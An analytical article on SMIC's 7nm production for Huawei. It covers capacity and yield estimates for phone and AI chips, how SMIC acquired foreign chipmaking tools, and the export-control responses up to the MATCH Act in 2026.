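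The sales forecasts of 2023 were too high. Allen reported that Huawei expected to sell about 20 million phones with 7nm chips that year, and the analysts' forecast of 60 million for 2024 would have brought the total to about 80 million within 16 months. The actual average since the launch has been about 32 million products a year. The research firm IDC, cited by VnExpress, counted nearly 47 million Huawei phones of all kinds shipped in China in 2025. Huawei overtook Apple and led the Chinese market for a full year for the first time since 2020. In the second quarter of 2026 its shipments grew by another 19.4 percent, according to IDC figures in Xinhua's *Huawei unveils high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026). These volumes are well short of the 240 million phones Huawei sold in 2019, but they are still production at scale.

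### How much 7nm capacity SMIC has

Allen's industry sources expected SMIC to reach a capacity of 50,000 wafers per month across its two advanced Shanghai factories by the end of 2024. In February 2026, Nikkei Asia, citing two unnamed people, reported that China was producing fewer than 20,000 wafers of "relatively advanced chips" and aimed to reach 100,000 within one to two years. KrASIA republished the article as *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*.

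The article does not give a period for the 20,000 wafers. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* treats it as a monthly figure, which must be right. At 550 dies per wafer, 20,000 wafers a year would yield 11 million Kirin chips even if every die worked, too few to account for Huawei's sales.

The 50,000 WPM forecast is not directly comparable with Nikkei's figure, which is less than half as large. The forecast was for SMIC's capacity, meaning what its machines could process, and it included 14nm chips. Nikkei's figure is for output across all of China, and it appears to exclude 14nm, because the article describes advanced chips as 10nm and below. If SMIC had reached 50,000 WPM and still devoted a third of it to 7nm, its 7nm capacity would have been about 16,700 WPM, which is consistent with Nikkei's figure.

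Patel and colleagues made a bolder forecast, which is easier to check because it covered only 7nm. They thought SMIC could easily reach 30,000 WPM of "actual production" in its first 7nm factory a few quarters after mid-2024. They had heard that the factory would have 15 immersion machines, and assumed that each would expose 165 wafers an hour, half the rate ASML claimed for its latest model, and that each wafer would need 60 exposures. Running nonstop for 30 days, the 15 machines would finish about 29,700 wafers. This leaves no time for maintenance, but the estimate is cautious in other ways, since Patel and colleagues thought only about 40 of the 60 layers needed such good machines. If Nikkei's sources are right, all of China was still producing less than two-thirds of that amount in early 2026. TSMC had used the same family of machines to take its first 7nm process past 100,000 WPM.

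Node names also make the comparison harder. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) summarised the Nikkei figures as covering chips at the 7nm and potentially the 5nm "performance levels". Nikkei described N+3 as an enhanced 7nm process intended to perform like 5nm, so Chinese "5nm" output in one article may refer to the same wafers as "7nm" output in another.

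SMIC's own accounts are little help in estimating how many advanced chips it makes. In the second quarter of 2026 the company had capacity for 1.1 million wafers a month and used 93.7 percent of it, according to TrendForce's *China's Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026). But SMIC counts in 8-inch wafers, and advanced chips use 12-inch ones, which have 2.25 times the area. Even if SMIC made all of Nikkei's 20,000 wafers, they would be about 4 percent of its capacity. A person familiar with SMIC's 7nm work told Nikkei that "the key bottleneck is still the quality and quantity of the output".

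### Why AI chips are harder

For an AI chip of 600 mm² (6 cm²), a D0 of 0.14 gives a yield of about 43 percent and a D0 of 0.65 gives about 2 percent. A wafer holds about 90 dies of that size, so SMIC would get about 39 good dies per wafer at the lower D0 and 2 at the higher. At $10,000 a wafer, each good die would cost about $260 or $5,400 respectively. The two D0 estimates were hard to distinguish using phone sales, but they imply a roughly 20-fold difference in the cost of an AI chip.

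In 2023 it was easy to overlook how much SMIC's output of AI chips depended on its defect density (D0). Allen thought SMIC could make perhaps 10 million AI chips a year at 35,000 wafers per month "even at low yields". Patel and colleagues reached a similar number for 30,000 wafers per month, assuming a 50 percent yield on dies the size of Nvidia's H100, which measures 814 mm². That yield requires a D0 of about 0.085 defects per cm², well below the 0.14 they had heard for SMIC. At 0.14 the yield would be 32 percent. At 0.65 it would be about half a percent, and annual output would be closer to 100,000 chips than to 10 million.

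However, designers of AI chips can avoid much of this loss. Most of the die consists of identical cores, and the manufacturer can switch off the faulty ones and sell the rest. Nvidia's A100 has 128 such blocks on the die and goes on sale with 108 working. Suppose that cores fill 80 percent of a 600 mm² die, that the chip can lose up to four of them, and that each defect hits a different core. The yield is then

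$$e^{-1.2 D_0} \sum_{k=0}^{4} \frac{(4.8 D_0)^k}{k!} e^{-4.8 D_0}$$

The first factor is the chance that the other 20 percent of the die has no defects, and the sum is the chance that the cores have at most four defects. The yield rises from 2 to about 37 percent with D0 at 0.65, and from 43 to about 84 percent with D0 at 0.14. The resulting chip is slower, and the true figures depend on the details of the design, but a phone-chip yield of 50 percent would not have ruled out AI chips.

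The reported yields of Huawei's Ascend AI chips fall in this range. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield had reached nearly 40 percent, up from about 20 percent a year earlier. For a 600 mm² die with no spare cores, 40 percent implies a D0 of about 0.15, very close to the figure that Patel and colleagues gave. With four spare cores, as in the example above, it implies about 0.6. Outsiders do not know how many faulty cores Huawei accepts, so they cannot use the reported yield to settle the argument about defect density.

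Output is also hard to interpret, because SMIC did not make all the dies. In 2024 TechInsights found a die made by TSMC inside an Ascend 910B. Allen's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a 2025 paper for CSIS, cited government officials who said TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend dies, which Huawei obtained through shell companies. The next model, the 910C, uses two dies, so this stock could have supplied about a million 910Cs.

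Jeffrey Kessler, who then ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, according to Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. Bloomberg's sources later said Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice its 2025 output, and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies of all types, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. That would put 2025 output above Kessler's maximum. The 910Cs for both years would need about 1.8 million dies, fewer than TSMC had reportedly supplied. Huawei had probably used some of the TSMC dies already, but 910C sales cannot show how many good dies SMIC was making.

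SMIC's contribution should be easier to identify in newer models, because Nikkei reported that SMIC makes the latest Ascend chips on its N+3 process. If SMIC made all 1.6 million dies planned for 2026, at 600 mm² each, it would need about 3,400 wafers a month at a 43 percent yield or 4,100 at 37 percent. At a 2 percent yield it would need 72,000, several times China's entire output. Huawei's plan is therefore feasible only if SMIC has few defects or Huawei accepts many chips with faulty cores.

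Phones and AI chips compete for the same wafers. According to Nikkei, the Chinese authorities help decide which designers get advanced capacity, and Huawei receives the most. In July, Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, called that capacity a more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia than the ability to design chips. In June, Feith (2026) cited an estimate of the resulting gap in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put Huawei's 2026 production at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s, or 1 to 2 percent of the US total of about 6.89 million.

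## How SMIC obtained its tools, and how governments responded

SMIC could not have built its 7nm production lines from Chinese machines alone. In 2023 industry experts told Allen, for his CSIS paper, that China's toolmakers together could supply less than 10 percent of the types of advanced equipment such a factory needs. No 7nm factory anywhere ran without American technology. SMIC must therefore have bought its foreign machines before any rule stopped it, bought them legally because the rules had gaps, or got them by breaking the rules. Each route calls for a different remedy. Stricter enforcement would address only the third, and a new sales ban would not affect machines already in Shanghai.

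### Machines SMIC already had

SMIC was selling 14nm chips by 2019. Because a factory can reuse most of its 14nm equipment at 7nm, SMIC owned nearly all the equipment it needed for 7nm before the US put it on the Entity List in December 2020. It had been working on N+2 since early 2020 at the latest, more than two years before the October 2022 rules. Allen thought that in 2021 SMIC needed more skill in running its machines, and not necessarily more machines. The October 2022 rules stopped Americans from helping, but his sources said SMIC kept getting significant technical advice from other foreigners.

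SMIC also stockpiled machines and possibly spare parts, before and after the listing. Equipment suppliers called their Chinese customers "non-market demand", meaning that they bought for strategic reasons, and chipmakers elsewhere complained that Chinese orders were delaying their own. The Financial Times found in customs data that China imported $5.0 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan, whose new controls were just starting. These purchases came too late to contribute much to the first Kirin 9000S chips, but they could support later production. The figures cover all Chinese buyers, including factories that make much older kinds of chip.

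Timing explains only part of how SMIC obtained its tools. SMIC said its 14nm factory could process 15,000 wafers per month at the end of 2020. By 2023, its estimated combined capacity for 14nm and 7nm chips was 35,000 wafers per month. Unless SMIC already had a large number of uninstalled machines when the US listed it, it must have bought a large share of its equipment afterwards.

### What the rules allowed

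The "uniquely required" wording of the December 2020 listing made it easy to keep selling tools to SMIC. Exporters truthfully pointed out that the wording did not cover their machines, and the Commerce Department frequently approved the sales. According to department documents reported by Reuters, it approved 188 licences worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers between November 2020 and April 2021.

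That number overstates what SMIC received. A licence permits a sale that may never take place, and SMIC reported capital spending of only about $4.5 billion in 2021. Allen's sources said that the department denied nearly all applications for SMIC's most advanced factories after August 2021, so the loosest period lasted about eight months. Even then, some equipment needed no licence, because the restrictions on SMIC covered only items of US origin and American companies build many of their machines in Singapore and Malaysia.

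The October 2022 rules barred American companies from shipping anything to SN1 and SN2, SMIC's two advanced factories in Shanghai. Suppliers could still sell many common tools to SMIC's other factories without a licence, unless they knew the buyer would use them for advanced chips. Suppliers had to check, and good practice included getting the customer to sign a statement of what the machine was for, so the control depended heavily on the customer telling the truth.

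The Dutch rules of September 2023 also left a gap in lithography, because ASML could still sell an older immersion machine, the NXT:1980i. Patel and colleagues pointed out that TSMC had used the 1980i to build up its first 7nm process, and that Intel had used the same series for its own. The rules covered machines with an overlay of 1.5 nm or better, overlay being the accuracy with which a machine places one exposure over another. ASML rated the 2000i, the first model under control, at 1.4 nm and the 1980Di, a common version of the older machine, at 1.6 nm. That 0.2 nm difference might affect a factory's yield, but it did not determine whether the factory could make 7nm chips. Patel and colleagues thought the 1980i was accurate enough even for 5nm.

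SMIC could also buy from other countries most of what American companies could no longer sell it. One source told Allen that Japanese firms were "gorging themselves on Chinese revenue" from complete machines, while Korean firms did the same with subsystems and spare parts. Other sources said Koreans were training Chinese staff to maintain the equipment.

Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's most advanced maker of flash memory, shows how much a ban by one country can do. In December 2022 the US cut YMTC off far more completely than it had ever cut off SMIC, and YMTC abandoned its plans for a new 232-layer memory chip. But by autumn 2023, newspapers were reporting that it was confident enough to restart advanced production, with the help of subsidies, Dutch and Japanese machines, American machines it already owned and better Chinese ones. YMTC had been working since 2019 to remove American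 suppliers and had put more than 800 staff on the task. This made it unusually well prepared, and a company taken by surprise might have recovered more slowly.

### Did SMIC break the rules?

Patel and colleagues made the more serious accusation that toolmakers were selling SMIC nearly everything they offered, supposedly for 28nm chips, while SMIC was "lying to the firms faces" and using the machines for 7nm. They suspected that some people at the toolmakers knew.

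The story is plausible because most of the equipment suits both generations, and Allen knew of Chinese chipmakers that had built factories to start at 28nm and move to more advanced chips later. But SMIC also has a large and growing number of real 28nm customers. Patel and colleagues produced no documents, and Allen's sources contradicted one another. One said the diversion of materials and spare parts was "rampant" even after October 2022. Others said the rumours about whole machines were entirely false, and that third parties, not American companies, were diverting the parts. Allen also heard that SMIC was buying American equipment through shell companies. Neither Allen nor the people who denied these claims had proof.

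He was more confident that Huawei had designed the chip with American software, most likely pirated. This is still an inference from dates. The software's suppliers had not been allowed to renew Huawei's licences since 2020, and as late as March 2023 Huawei was announcing a breakthrough only in design tools for 14nm.

Evidence of illegal machine sales emerged later, though of a different kind from the one Patel and colleagues described. In February 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) announced a settlement with Applied Materials, a large Californian toolmaker, and its Korean subsidiary. Evertiq's *Applied Materials to pay $252 million over illegal exports to China* (2026) explains that the case concerned ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Fenwick's *Applied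 Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) counts 56 unlawful shipments to SMIC, worth about $126 million. The penalty was twice that value, the legal maximum.

Applied Materials had sent partly built machines and components to Korea, finished and tested them there, and shipped them on to SMIC. It argued that the work in Korea had turned them into something new. According to Hoodline's *Santa Clara chip titan hit with 252 million China export penalty* (2026), the Bureau rejected this and held that the machines were still American. Applied Materials (2026) blamed its own "misunderstanding" of the regulations. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their inquiries without action, according to TrendForce.

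The case shows that Applied Materials, an American company, supplied SMIC with whole machines without the required licences. It does not show that SMIC lied about their purpose or used them to make 7nm chips. The shipments ended in July 2022, so they are not evidence of whether anyone broke the October 2022 rules. They equalled only 0.3 percent of the value that the Commerce Department licensed for SMIC in those six months. Factories use ion implanters for both older and newer kinds of chips, so the department might well have approved some of the sales if Applied Materials had asked.

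This case took more than three years to settle, so other violations may still come to light. Manufacturing Dive mentions one other penalty, a $500,000 fine in 2024 on the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries for sending wafers, not tools, to an SMIC affiliate. On the public evidence, SMIC got most of its machines legally.

### The new rules of 2023 and 2024

On 17 October 2023, seven weeks after the phone's launch, the US revised its rules to close part of the 1980i gap. It extended its control to immersion machines with an overlay of up to 2.4 nm if they were going to a Chinese factory that made advanced chips. It claimed authority over these machines even if only a tiny share of their parts were American, unless the exporting country had an equivalent control. SMIC could no longer legally receive a 1980i for a 7nm factory, but it still could for a 28nm factory. If Patel and colleagues were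 right about how SMIC used its 28nm purchases, the new rule left that route open.

The US started work on the October rules before the Mate 60 Pro launched. Reuters reported at the end of June 2023, two months before the launch, that the US was preparing to keep more Dutch machines out of about half a dozen Chinese factories, including one of SMIC's. The phone made it politically harder to leave the gap open, and may have influenced the final text. It had even less influence on the Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023, which the governments had agreed on in January.

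The Dutch government next acted against stockpiling. Its rules let companies complete deliveries under existing licences until 1 January 2024. On that day ASML disclosed that the government had partly revoked a licence for two of its newest immersion models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, which affected a few customers in China. Bloomberg reported that American officials had asked ASML to cancel some shipments. Because the grace period was almost over, the decision can have stopped only a few machines.

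The Netherlands did not require its own licence for the 1980i and the similar 1970i until September 2024. ASML called this a technical change, because it would now apply for licences to The Hague instead of Washington, and expected no effect on its finances. The Dutch requirement was broader than the American one in that it applied no matter which factory in China was buying. The Dutch government could still grant licences, so sales were not banned.

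In December 2024 the US targeted tools that American companies build abroad and the foreign companies that had replaced American suppliers. It restricted 24 more types of equipment, added 140 organisations to the Entity List, including Chinese toolmakers and several factories with suspected links to Huawei, and extended the FDPR to chipmaking equipment from other countries. The extended rule applied to machines from Singapore, Malaysia, South Korea and Taiwan, which addressed two of the gaps Allen had described. The US exempted Japan and the Netherlands because they had their own controls, although they had supplied most of China's equipment imports in the summer of 2023. The package also restricted the memory used in AI chips, so its purpose went well beyond Huawei's phones.

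In 2023, Allen doubted that the Dutch and Japanese rules would be effective without something like the FDPR. When Japan restricted sales of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Japanese suppliers legally moved some production to Korean subsidiaries and joint ventures.

### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress proposed to settle the differences between the allies through American law. According to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*, they introduced the bill in the House on 2 April 2026, and it has 19 Republican and 9 Democratic cosponsors.

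As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) would give the Commerce and State departments 60 days to list the equipment that China cannot yet make in high volume and to a comparable standard. The departments would press allied governments to block its sale. After 150 days, they would have to certify that every allied supplier country had done so, or impose American controls on machines from those that had not. They could extend that deadline once, by up to 90 days. The U.S. could enforce the controls by claiming authority over foreign machines with any American content, or by restricting the American parts that go into them. The law would expire after five years.

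The bill targets the gaps that SMIC used. It would cover all immersion DUV machines "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", which would end the argument over where to draw the line between the 1980i and the 2000i. It would also ban sales of these machines to all of China except existing foreign-owned factories, so a Chinese buyer could no longer obtain one by promising to make 28nm chips.

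The bill's ban on servicing is the only part that would affect machines SMIC already has. It would deny repairs, calibration, software updates, training and remote advice to any Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. SMIC's lithography machines would not stop working immediately, and the company may have stored parts, but multi-patterning requires such precise alignment that poor maintenance would probably reduce yield before it stopped production.

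The bill names five Chinese chip companies, including SMIC, Huawei and Hua Hong, and ten toolmakers. Including Hua Hong, another contract chipmaker in Shanghai, matters because SMIC has reportedly licensed its N+2 and N+3 processes to it, and a rule that blocks shipments to SMIC's factories does not stop another company from running the same processes in its own. The bill would treat Hua Hong's factories like SMIC's, and would do the same to any Chinese company with a technology-transfer agreement with either, but it could not undo transfers SMIC had already made.

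The Dutch government objects above all to the bill's reach. Its foreign ministry told Politico that such extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the foreign trade minister, told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. Members of parliament argued instead, in a letter to Congress, that Washington risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). The European Union has sided with the Netherlands. Its trade chief, Maros Sefcovic, raised concerns about the bill after a meeting of EU trade ministers (The Star, *EU backs Netherlands in fight over US curbs on ASML’s China business*, 2026).

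JP Morgan estimates that the US law would cut ASML's revenue by 10 percent and its earnings per share by about 12 percent (Pascoe, 2026, *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%*). In the worst case, ASML could lose half of what it earns from servicing immersion machines in China. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion.

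Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, said in October that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. Supporters of the bill answer that this would take too long to help China. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that China could not make its own chips without these tools and probably would not be able to "for years to come". American Compass, a conservative think tank, publicised a letter supporting the bill, which said that China was exploiting gaps in the current controls.

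Both sides overstate their case. Mast's statement leaves out the machines SMIC already owns. Dassen is right that restrictions encourage substitution, as YMTC's 800 staff show. But China had decided to replace foreign tools long before this bill, and its toolmakers were gaining market share while ASML could still freely sell immersion machines there. Doug Fuller of Copenhagen Business School estimated that Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 8.5 percent in 2020 to 25 percent in the first ten months of 2022. Almost all of those sales were of tools for older generations of chip, and few were for the most critical steps. China would keep trying to replace foreign tools even if it could buy more lithography machines, but a complete ban would guarantee Chinese lithography companies a home market they now share with ASML.

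Mast's committee approved the MATCH Act on 22 April. In July, Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the bill would be part of a package of changes to the Senate's annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach the act to the final defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congressional leaders had not yet released the defence bill's text, and the MATCH Act was not law.

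By then, negotiators had softened the servicing rules. Faisal reports that ASML and others would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas the original bill required officials to refuse it. The effect on SMIC's existing factories would therefore depend on how officials handled the applications, as it had after December 2020.
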